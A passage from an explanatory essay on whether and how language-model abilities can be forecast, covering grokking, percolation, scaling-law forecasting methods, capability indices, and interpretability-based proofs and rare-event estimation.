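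Real text fits the theory less neatly. In Pythia, a family of openly available language models, the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions draw on many pieces at once. They also say that learning might be smooth at every level, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise from the random seed, because each size had only one run. The experiments by Zhao and colleagues show that the concern about noise was justified.

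*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) gives more evidence that sudden improvements can occur beneath a smooth loss curve. It divides the loss by groups of examples and by the directions in which the weights move, and finds many abrupt improvements that are not visible in the average. Each one becomes harder to see in the average as more of them occur at different times.

How often a skill is useful may not be enough to predict when a model will learn it. In the domino model from *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), a skill may start to develop only when an earlier one is complete. This changes the predicted relation between the effect of more training and the effect of more weights, and the new prediction seems to match published results better. Some skills also depend on others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which language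 models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

### When scattered facts join up

Another way to derive a threshold is percolation theory, which physicists use to study how fluids pass through porous rock. Lubana and colleagues applied the theory to a small transformer learning an artificial language in which only certain nouns and properties go together.

Suppose the training text says that men walk, that men can be stoic, and that lawyers walk. A reader might infer that lawyers can be stoic too, without having seen the two words together, because a chain connects them: lawyer, walk, man, stoic. If telephones only ring, no chain connects them to lawyers, and the reader has no reason to infer that lawyers ring.

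Now draw every noun and every property as a dot, and a line for each pair that appears in the text. With few lines, the dots form small separate islands. If the lines fall at random, a single large cluster starts to form when their number reaches about

√(number of nouns × number of properties)

For 100 nouns and 400 properties, the threshold is √40,000, or 200 lines, which is 0.5% of the 40,000 possible pairs. Above the threshold, the largest cluster grows quickly, and a model that can follow chains can generalise to a large share of the pairs it has never seen. With four times as many properties, the threshold doubles to 400 lines. When Lubana and colleagues increased the number of properties in their language, the model began to generalise later, and the theory predicted the shift.

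The curve bends at this threshold rather than jumping, because the large cluster starts small. But the experiment also produced more abrupt changes. The model learned grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, it went from almost no success to perfect accuracy at choosing verbs that suited their subjects and objects, and soon afterwards it suddenly got better at unscrambling sentences. Lubana and colleagues argue that researchers should call an ability emergent only if several tasks improve together and the model has learned a structure those tasks share. This is close to the physicists' demand for a compact internal description.

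The architecture can also impose a threshold. A single unit can't compute XOR, however its output is scored. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers, and presents it as a counterexample to the idea that jumps are a mirage. It is a good counterexample to the claim that all jumps are mirages, but it doesn't show that the arithmetic jumps in GPT-3 had the same cause.

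### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found networks that suddenly began to generalise long after they had memorised their training examples. They trained small transformers on tables of simple operations, such as division in a number system that wraps around at 97 as a clock wraps around at 12, and withheld part of each table for testing. In one run, the network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps but did no better than chance on the rest. After almost a million steps, it got nearly all of those right too. (Other researchers later worked out how a network of this kind adds.)

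Anyone who had stopped the run at 100,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise. Its score on the training examples was already perfect, so nobody could have predicted the change from that score.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace the delay in grokking to the overall size of the network's weights. A network with large weights can fit its training examples in many ways, but it does well on new examples only when the size of its weights is within a narrower range. If training starts with large weights, the network memorises quickly and then drifts slowly towards that range. They used this explanation to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on the kind of mathematical tables where Power and colleagues had found it. So for a given task, the delay depends a great deal on how the network is trained.

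Grokking in its original form probably explains few of the jumps in large language models, because it requires many passes over the same examples and developers train language models on most of their text only about once. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) argues that researchers have to redefine grokking for this setting. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) did so by tracking when a model had been exposed to the key phrases in pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. It found that generalisation arrived late for five kinds of grammatical rule.

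*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes a different delay, in networks that are trained on each example only once and never go through a stage of memorising. Their scores on both training and test examples stay poor while useful internal features build up gradually, and then the networks suddenly master the whole task. This is a more plausible model of what might happen in a large language model, and it means that a model can make progress while its score stays flat, even when there is no partial answer to give credit for.

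### Which jumps survive?

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends checking whether a jump remains when the scoring method, test examples or prompt changes, and whether it corresponds to a change in the model's mechanism. GPT-3's jumps in arithmetic fail the first check. The share of answers the models got entirely right did jump, but scores that give partial credit rise steadily.

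The jump on MMLU persists under continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that MMLU scores began to rise only when loss fell to about 2.2. The probability of the right answer and the Brier score also stayed flat until about the same loss and then improved, both on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. But MMLU also tests whether a model can use the multiple-choice format, so part of the jump may reflect skill with that format.

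The most convincing case of a real jump comes from Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied Pythia models with between 14 million and 410 million weights, using ten seeds for each size and copies of the weights saved throughout training. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the right number stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The probability itself jumped, so strict scoring did not cause the jump. The timing varied with the seed. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and some of the smaller ones never learned it.

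Baherwani and colleagues also found the mechanism. As the probability jumped, several attention heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on particular earlier tokens, such as the one to copy. The researchers then gave the model saved just before the jump the attention patterns that its 16 most important heads had just after it. This restored most of the missing performance.

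These are small models and narrow tasks, and the jumps occur during training rather than from one model size to the next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the mechanisms inside models, accepts that some jumps remain when ability is scored continuously, but leaves open which of them reflect real changes in mechanism. Broad abilities such as programming draw on many pieces of knowledge, so they are more likely to improve gradually, although their scores can still jump on long tasks that allow no mistakes. For a narrow skill, a low score may be a poor guide to how close a model is to acquiring it. Just before the jump, the Pythia models gave the right number almost no probability, even though they already had most of what the task required apart from those attention patterns.

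## How well are larger models forecast from smaller ones?

Since 2024, researchers have developed several ways to predict a language model's task scores from weaker models or from an early stage of its own training. Some report average errors of about two percentage points. Such an error means little unless we know how much stronger the predicted models were, and whether the researchers already had those models' scores when they chose their method. It is also much easier to predict an average score on familiar tests than to predict when a model will first manage a particular task.

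### Pooling public models

Developers usually release a family of models in three to five sizes, which is too few to fit a reliable curve. To get more points, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto) pools 77 public models from 21 families. It compares them on a scale built from their scores on eight standard benchmarks instead of using training compute, because some families get far more ability out of the same compute than others.

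Principal component analysis of the models' benchmark scores finds the few weighted sums of those scores that best reproduce the whole table. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so one weighted sum accounts for nearly 80% of the variation and three account for about 97%. The first sum is roughly a measure of general ability. Within a family of models, it rises by an almost constant amount with each tenfold increase in compute, but that amount differs greatly between families. It is 0.52 for Meta's Llama 2 models and only 0.13 for Meta's older OPT models.

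Ruan and colleagues could then express any model's ability as the compute that a Llama 2 model would have needed to match it. For a task of unscrambling words, they fitted the curve

score = 1 / (1 + e^(6.11 − 2x))

where x is the base-10 logarithm of that equivalent compute, in units of 10²¹ operations. The curve gives 11% at 10²³ operations, 47% at 10²⁴ and 87% at 10²⁵. Someone with only one model at each of these sizes might well report a jump.

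To test the method, they fitted curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, then used them to predict the performance of the other 30. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the limit to a quarter of that compute because too many of the weaker models already had nearly perfect scores. The table gives the typical error of the predictions (the root mean squared error) in percentage points.

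| Task | Using the three weighted sums | Using training compute alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 6 | 11 |
| Questions in Persian | 6 | 14 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 11 | 25 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 10 | 35 |

All four tasks come from the 2022 list of emergent abilities. An error of 10 points is substantial, but scores on these tasks can go from near zero to near 100%. Predictions based on compute alone were much less accurate.

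Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them against models that didn't exist yet, which is unusual in this field. By September they had tested them on 20 new models, including a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, and they report that the formulas still predicted well.

The registered predictions were formulas rather than scores. To use one, a forecaster needs the new model's results on the standard benchmarks, so the model must already have been trained and tested. The method can then predict how the model will do on another task from how well it answers exam questions and writes short programs, which is useful when the other task is expensive to run. Using standard benchmark scores and weaker models' results, the method predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, a set of tasks that take many steps, with a typical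 error of about 1.5 points. On a similar test called AgentBoard, its prediction for GPT-4 was off by about 6 points. For a model nobody has trained, a developer would first have to forecast the three weighted sums of benchmark scores from compute, which adds another source of error.

### Signs of an ability that has not appeared

If every existing model scores at the level of guessing, the scores show no trend to extrapolate to larger models. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) got some information from such models by finetuning small ones, which means training them further on examples of the task. Finetuned models begin to beat guessing at a higher loss than models given only a few examples in the prompt, and using more finetuning examples raises that loss further.

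The method uses that shift. Snell and colleagues assume that the score stays flat until the model's loss L falls to some value E, and then rises in a straight line:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

They finetune many saved copies of a small model on different numbers of examples, D, and fit a formula for how the threshold moves:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

Finally, setting D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt predicts the loss at which a model will start to succeed without finetuning.

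They fitted this to OpenLLaMA models with 3 billion weights and checked it against versions with 7 and 13 billion, on four benchmarks. Every predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one in loss, and several were much closer. A margin of 0.1 is fairly wide, since according to the Chinchilla formula, going from 3 to 7 billion weights on the same text lowers loss by only about 0.06.

On the exam benchmark MMLU, the predictions worked for models trained with at most 4.3 times the compute of the smaller ones. The limit was 3.9 times on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and only about twice on the other two tasks. Snell and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores, which spanned a 1,000-fold increase in compute. OpenAI could forecast that far because its small models could already solve some of the problems.

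Snell and colleagues also made one real forecast, for a hard programming benchmark called APPS. None of the Llama 2 models, which have up to 70 billion weights, could do it; the best solved 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that a Llama 2 model would begin to succeed at about 325 billion weights, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has trained a Llama 2 model that large, so the forecast remains untested. They also don't know why finetuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change that more pretraining would have brought about anyway, or it may bring out something the model could already nearly do. The method also needs at least a few hundred examples of the task, so someone must have thought of the ability in advance.

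Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, criticize most methods for forecasting emergent abilities for fitting their curves partly to models that already have the ability. They looked instead for trends hidden by a flat overall score. Using 56 models, they sorted the questions in several multiple-choice benchmarks by difficulty. On the easiest questions, models first got better with scale, then worse, then better again. On the hardest, they got worse before they got better. These trends can cancel out. For example, if accuracy rises from 50% to 60% on the easy half of a test and falls from 20% to 10% on the hard half, overall accuracy stays at 35%.

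One of their hard questions suggests why bigger models sometimes do worse. It asks in which direction heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the right answer, "cold to hot without external energy", an average probability of 18%, the lowest of the four options. They gave 29% to the option that would be right without the "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation will do worse here than one that guesses at random.

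Wu and Lo's forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, fits one curve to scores on easy questions and another to scores on hard ones, using only models from before the overall score starts to rise sharply. It then extends both curves and averages them. On MMLU, this method predicted the rise, but an ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the same models did not.

It is hard to judge how much credit this deserves, because the evidence is a set of charts with no error figure. Wu and Lo used data that included the stronger models to pick, by eye, the point where the score starts to rise sharply, and fitted their curves only to the data before it. A forecaster working in real time wouldn't know that the rise was about to begin. Wu and Lo also chose polynomials of degree 5 for easy questions and 2 for hard ones to suit the patterns they had already seen. This choice matters because a degree-5 polynomial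 can turn sharply up or down just beyond the last data point.

### Ranking recipes for tool use

Other researchers have tried to predict which of several training recipes will turn out best, without predicting the scores. Zhang, Yan and colleagues did this for tool use, the ability to call other programs, in *Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges*. Their models couldn't use tools until they were finetuned at the end, so early tests of tool use wouldn't have helped.

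The researchers searched 42 other benchmarks for proxies for tool-use performance. A good proxy had to correlate with tool-use scores across existing models, and its scores had to depend much more on the choice of training text than on random variation in training. Chinese reading comprehension met the second criterion very well. The researchers then trained models under six recipes, which combined three ways of filtering the text with two learning-rate schedules, and ranked the recipes by a weighted average of the proxy scores.

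Six recipes make 15 pairs, so random guessing would put 7 or 8 of them in the wrong order. At the end of pretraining, Zhang and colleagues got 0 to 2 wrong, depending on the model size and the tool-use test. After 14% of the training text they got 3 to 5 wrong, but three of those errors were ties. The two schedules differ only near the end of training, so the paired models still had identical scores at that stage. For models with 7 billion weights, every pair that wasn't tied was in the right order.

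Still, the recipes made little difference. On one tool-use test, the models with 1.8 billion weights all scored between 21.9 and 23.9, while those with 7 billion scored between 56.2 and 59.5. The method ranks recipes within each size but doesn't forecast the much larger gain from one size to the next.

### How often downstream curves fail

In 2025, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined published results for 46 tasks to see how often scores followed a smooth curve that could have been extrapolated. Scores did so on 18 tasks (39%). On the rest, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, or were too noisy or had too little trend to fit. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also reverse its conclusion. For example, changing the text used to measure loss could change which of two training corpora looked better.

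This is a serious problem for anyone who picks one task and extends its curve, because a good fit on a few chosen tasks is weak evidence that other tasks can be forecast. Some of the 61% may still be predictable, since a different score or more models might reveal a trend, as they did for the arithmetic tasks.

Some forecasts fail because the small models were badly trained. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) blame poorly chosen hyperparameters for the common belief that scaling laws for loss become unreliable below about 100 million weights. Hyperparameters are the settings a developer picks before training, such as the size of the training steps. The team trained models of 4 to 34 million weights with randomly chosen settings and kept the best result at each size. With 4 settings per size they saw no law, and with 16 they still could not estimate one reliably.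 With 256 they got an accurate law, which they checked on models of up to 268 million weights.

Small models are more sensitive to the choice of settings. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore include a good setting about 28% of the time at the smaller size and 73% at the larger. A researcher who tries four settings at every size will make the small models look worse than they are, and the curve of loss against model size will be too steep.

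Even with good tuning, forecasts far beyond the data can be unreliable. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs at each size, the curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes, mainly because the estimate of the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text varied greatly from sample to sample. This estimate also affected their comparison of two places to put a standard operation inside a transformer, where the same runs supported opposite forecasts for very large models. One design stayed ahead at every size if they assumed that both would reach the same lowest loss, but the other eventually overtook it if they let the lowest losses differ.

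They advise using small experiments to choose between designs, not to predict particular abilities. They argue that models trained on the same text with equal loss have about equal abilities, so a design that reaches a given loss with less compute is better, whatever those abilities are. The argument fails when developers change the training text, as they often do.

### Forecasting the rest of a training run

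If no simple curve fits every task, a neural network might learn the different curve shapes from examples. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained one on the histories of 144 public training runs, each scored on 66 tasks. The network takes a model's scores so far and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 pieces of text, and predicts the model's score after any further amount of training.

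Hu and colleagues showed the network the first 20% of new runs and had it forecast the remaining 80%. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for S-shaped curves that predict scores from loss. The curves had an advantage, because they were given the true future loss. The network also handled models up to twelve times larger than any it was trained on, and one with a partly different architecture. It gives a range with each forecast, and 77.6% of the actual scores fell inside ranges meant to hold 80%.

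Most of the improvement came from using each model's own earlier scores, and only about a tenth came from the text probabilities. Much of the forecasting skill therefore comes from extrapolating scores that have already begun to change.

How good an error of 1.99 points is depends on how much the scores vary. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from past runs gives an error of 3.9 points, and the network's error is 2.0. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the network reduces the error only from 7.0 points to 5.3. On HellaSwag, where models choose the most likely ending to a description, it reduces the error from 6.6 points to 0.5. Hu and colleagues tested only tasks with a fixed set of answers, and the results may differ for tasks where a model has to write something. The forecaster also has to start training the large model before using the method to predict its scores.

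Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, get more information out of each early model by having it read a solution that an expert has written. At every token they record how probable the model found the expert's choice, how highly it ranked that choice and how uncertain it was. A model that can't solve a problem may still find the crucial steps likely when it sees them, so these measures can improve while the score stays flat. (They may still miss a jump like the one in the Pythia models, where the probability itself rose suddenly.)

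For each task, the researchers choose one of 80 such measures by checking which early trend best predicts slightly later results. For one model with 7 billion weights, they forecast scores about 18 times further into training than the data they had fitted. Their average error over ten tasks was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 when they predicted from loss and 5.5 from compute.

The errors varied widely across tasks. The new method was best on five of the ten. It missed by 0.1 points on MMLU and 0.3 on HellaSwag, but by 6.9 on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, where the forecast from compute was almost exactly right. On another set of science questions, the new method missed by 4.9 points, while the forecast from loss was nearly perfect. Because these results come from a single training run, some of the near-perfect forecasts are probably luck, both for the new method and for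 the others.

There is broader evidence that expert solutions help to rank models. Across 18 reasoning models and six hard benchmarks, a combination of the measures had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' scores on tasks left out of the fitting, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text. Patel and colleagues also used tiny models to rank 25 training datasets by how well a model with a billion weights would perform after training on each. They put more than 85% of the pairs in the right order, using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's training compute.

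### What a given amount of compute can buy

A developer may care more about the score a good team could reach with a given compute budget than about the score of a typical model. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated this from about 7,000 models, most of them finetuned or otherwise post-trained by various developers. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve meant to lie above 98% of the scores at each level of pretraining compute. At 10²⁴ operations, the curves reach 83% on a test of following instructions and 42% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

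They then tested whether a curve fitted to one period would hold for models released in the next. It held on four of the six benchmarks, meaning that the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. It did not hold on competition mathematics, where the estimated score within reach of a model with 13 billion weights rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends more on knowledge, the estimate for a model of that size rose from 15% to 52%.

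This fits the earlier results on loss as a predictor. Pretrained models were already close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics, so better post-training could raise mathematics scores much more. A limit estimated from past models applies only to the methods people had tried by then.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately compared periods only where their ranges of compute overlapped, so they tested whether a relation lasts over time and did not directly test whether it holds for models larger than those in the data. Accounting for compute also reduced the error less than one might expect. Over all six benchmarks, the average error in the share of models below the line was 2.2 points for the curve and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

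### Hindsight and foresight

| Method | How far it reached | Error | Did the results already exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums of benchmark scores | From models with up to 8.4·10²² operations to much stronger ones | 6 to 11 points on four tasks | Yes for 30 models, no for 20 later ones |
| Finetuning small models | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | Within 0.1 in loss | Yes, except for the untested APPS forecast |
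| Slice-and-Sandwich | Past the start of the rise | Charts only | Yes |
| Stand-ins for tool use | From 14% of pretraining to the end | 3 to 5 of 15 pairs | Yes |
| Neural network trained on past runs | From 20% of a run to the end | 2.0 points | Yes |
| Reading expert solutions | 18 times further into one run | 2.4 points | Yes |
| Attainable scores by compute | The next period, at similar compute | 2.2 points in the share of models below the curve | Yes |

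All these researchers kept some results out of the fitting, so they didn't test their formulas on the same data they fitted them to. But if the results already exist, a researcher can still try several cutoffs, curve shapes or sets of tasks and keep whichever predicts best. Publishing the formula first prevents this, so the check on 20 later models is stronger evidence than its size suggests. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's programming scores before it had the results, but published the forecast only afterwards.

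Only the finetuning method and Slice-and-Sandwich are designed to predict when models will gain an ability they don't yet have, and the finetuning method has been shown to work only up to about four times the compute of the smaller models. Developers have often increased compute by more than that between generations. GPT-4 probably took several dozen times as much compute as GPT-3.

### Trends at the frontier

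Outsiders who want to forecast the leading companies' next models usually can't see their smaller models or their loss. They can extend a trend in published scores. Any one benchmark is a poor basis for this, because models go from failing it to getting nearly everything right within a few years. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by giving each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, all chosen so that

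score ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.2, a model with an ability of 130 should score 12%, one with 140 should score 50%, and one with 150 should score 88%. Easy benchmarks distinguish between weak models and hard ones between strong models, and models tested on both kinds make it possible to put all the estimates on one scale. The scale's units are arbitrary, and Epoch set them by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

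A forecast based on the index's trend before April 2024 would have been too low, because progress sped up that month. The best score had been rising by about 8 points a year, and then rose by about 15. Extending the earlier trend to the end of 2025 would have predicted a rise of about 13 points, but the actual rise was about 25. The 12-point shortfall is more than half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. There was no sign of the speed-up in the earlier scores, and a trend fitted to the old training methods could not account for the shift to reasoning models.

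Someone who expects a future model to have an ability of 150 on an index can put that number into the formula to forecast the model's score on a particular benchmark. But the formula also requires the benchmark's difficulty, which Epoch can estimate well only after some models have got part of the benchmark right. If every model fails completely, Epoch can infer only that the difficulty is above the best model's ability.

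Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of a trend in one ability, hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic released the model only to selected organisations because it was so skilled at this. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It concluded that the jump in exploiting software flaws was real and that the model was about seven months ahead of trend. It was unclear whether the model was much better at finding flaws in practice.

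A forecaster following the trend would have expected this level of skill in about November 2026. That forecast is good enough for many purposes, and its error is smaller than the one on the general index. But a software maintenance team that had planned its repairs around the trend would have had seven fewer months than it expected. The forecast was also possible only because evaluators had tested earlier models on exploiting flaws and found some skill.

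## Can abilities be worked out from the weights?

A model's finished weights determine how it will respond to any input, so someone who has them doesn't need to guess how the model differs from earlier ones. We worked out the XOR network's ability from its weights with a few lines of algebra. Researchers have done something similar for a few small trained networks. They have also traced how parts of large language models work, but nearly always to explain an ability they had already seen.

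### A network that adds by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with about 227,000 weights to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112, subtracting 113 if the sum was more than 112, so that 100 + 20 gave 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

An ordinary clock shows how rotation can add. Nine hours is a turn of 270 degrees, and five hours is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which leaves the hand at 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The network does much the same with sines and cosines:

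1. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It combines these using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is right and less than 1 if c is wrong.
4. It does this for several values of k and adds up the results.

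With only one value of k, some wrong answer would always score 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from the right answer's score of 1. This network used five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network. When they kept only the parts of its final scores that belonged to the five values of k, its loss fell by 70%, so the rest had been slight noise. Removing any one of the five made the loss much worse. If the account is right, the scores depend on the relu units only through ten quantities, a sine and a cosine for each k. When they removed those ten, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing at random among 113 answers.

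This network grokked, meaning that it memorised its training pairs within about 1,400 passes through them but did badly on new pairs until roughly pass 10,000. Two internal measures began to change long before that. The loss when the researchers kept only the five values of k started to fall soon after pass 1,400, and the loss on the training pairs when they removed those five rose over the same period. The network was gradually coming to rely on rotation even for pairs it had memorised, while its test score hardly moved.

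Neither measure could have been used at the time to predict the jump in the test score. Nanda and colleagues needed the five values of k to calculate either measure, and they had found those values by studying the finished network. They also tracked how strongly the weights were concentrated on a few values of k, which can be measured without knowing the values, but this concentration rose sharply only when the test score did. They say they have no way to predict when such a jump will come. Their explanation of the ability is very complete, but they worked it out after the ability had appeared.

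An explanation of one network also doesn't automatically apply to another. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that other researchers found networks that do the same kind of addition by a different method, which they called "pizza" to distinguish it from the "clock". *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reproduced the result for addition modulo 113 and extended it to other mathematical operations. It could describe the whole family of mechanisms a network might learn for these tasks, but which of them a particular network learned, and in what order, seemed arbitrary.

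Thinking about mechanisms has produced at least one successful forecast. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) starts from the idea that memorising needs larger weights as training examples are added, whereas a general method needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. With few enough examples, memorising should therefore need smaller weights than the general method. If training favours small weights, a network that has already learned the general method should then lose it when trained further on a small enough set. Nobody had reported this, and when the researchers tried it, test accuracy collapsed as predicted. But they derived the prediction from a theory about training, not from the weights of a particular network.

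### Turning understanding into a guarantee

A computer can check all 12,769 sums in an instant, so reading the addition network's weights saved no work. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether understanding a network could replace some of the testing. They trained 151 small transformers, identical except for the random seed, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. This task has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs.

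They studied one of these networks closely. Its single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number that is one smaller, so 20 gets about 480 times as much as 15. The network then copies whatever it attends to. It therefore makes most of its mistakes on very small numbers, which it copies less reliably, or when other numbers are close to the largest.

Each of their proofs has two parts. A program takes in a network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument shows that, for any network with this design, the number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. The researchers wrote 102 such programs, which use different amounts of their understanding of how the networks work. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

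| Method | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 1.4·10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all much smaller numbers alike | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding two error terms | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second method works because attention produces a weighted average. For example, if the network gets simpler inputs such as [50, 20, 20, 40] and [50, 31, 31, 40] right, it must also get their mixture, [50, 20, 31, 40], right. This method takes about four million times less arithmetic than trying every input and loses less than five percentage points.

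The shorter proofs also replace parts of the network with simplified versions. For example, one table of numbers controls how much attention each number gets, and a single pattern in it is about 620 times as strong as the next. A proof can use that pattern alone, but it then has to assume that whatever it left out causes the largest possible error. Suppose there are 100 leftover terms, each either +1 or −1. If their signs are random, their sum will usually be within about 10 of zero, but a proof has to allow for 100. These allowances multiply when one simplified part feeds into another. In one attempt, the allowance was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

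Gross and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle to proofs about larger networks. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up from layer to layer. When the simplified version was closer to the real network, the guarantee was generally better for the same amount of computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations that researchers have found by other means.

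These proofs come closer to deriving an ability than the work on addition does. The researchers gained their understanding by studying one network, but their programs then gave valid guarantees for the other 150 from their weights. Someone who trained a 152nd could get a guaranteed minimum accuracy before testing it. They would have to know in advance that the task was to find the largest number, and roughly how such networks do it, so a proof like this can't reveal an ability that nobody has thought to ask about.

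### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, wants to calculate a network's behaviour from its structure without proving anything. If 100 terms are left over in a calculation, a proof has to allow for the worst case. ARC would instead assume that the terms are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise, and estimate their total as zero, give or take 10. ARC also doesn't expect people to understand the resulting explanation, which could be as long as the network itself, provided that an algorithm can use it.

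ARC is mainly interested in behaviour too rare to find by testing. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, so a tester would need around 10¹⁸ random trials to see it once. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately with a few million trials, then multiply the estimates.

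*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a model's most likely next token, given random sequences of tokens as input. The models were small transformers with one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton first ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input to measure these frequencies, then picked tokens that were the most likely next token on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost never turn up an input that produced the chosen token.

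Two of the methods use importance sampling. They look for inputs that make the event more likely, then correct the estimate for using those inputs more often. If an event requires an opening token that appears once in a million inputs, a tester can use that token in half of all trials and count each success as two millionths of a success. The other two methods extrapolate from the numbers inside the model. The better one splits the model's last internal list of numbers into two parts that are uncorrelated across the 65,536 runs. It then treats the parts as independent and pairs every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial cases.

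Importance sampling did best, followed by the pairing method. The simplest extrapolation was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. All four methods run the model, so none of them works from the weights alone. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue extrapolation. If a model scrambles its input with a cryptographic function, no practical search will find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the scrambled results as random makes it easy to estimate how often that output occurs.

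*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with a new way of scoring the estimates and a method that breaks the event into stages. For instance, an event with a probability of 10⁻⁸ might consist of eight stages, each with a one in ten chance once the previous stage has occurred. This method also relies on running the model.

### Averages without a single run

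In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated a network's average output without running it. Their networks had ReLU units and random weights, and the inputs were drawn from a normal distribution.

A single unit's average output can be calculated from its weights if the distribution of its inputs is known. Suppose a unit has two independent inputs, each following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their weights are 3 and 4. The weighted sum then follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The unit applies relu, which replaces negative sums with 0, so its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Running the unit on 10,000 random inputs would estimate this average with a typical error of 0.03.

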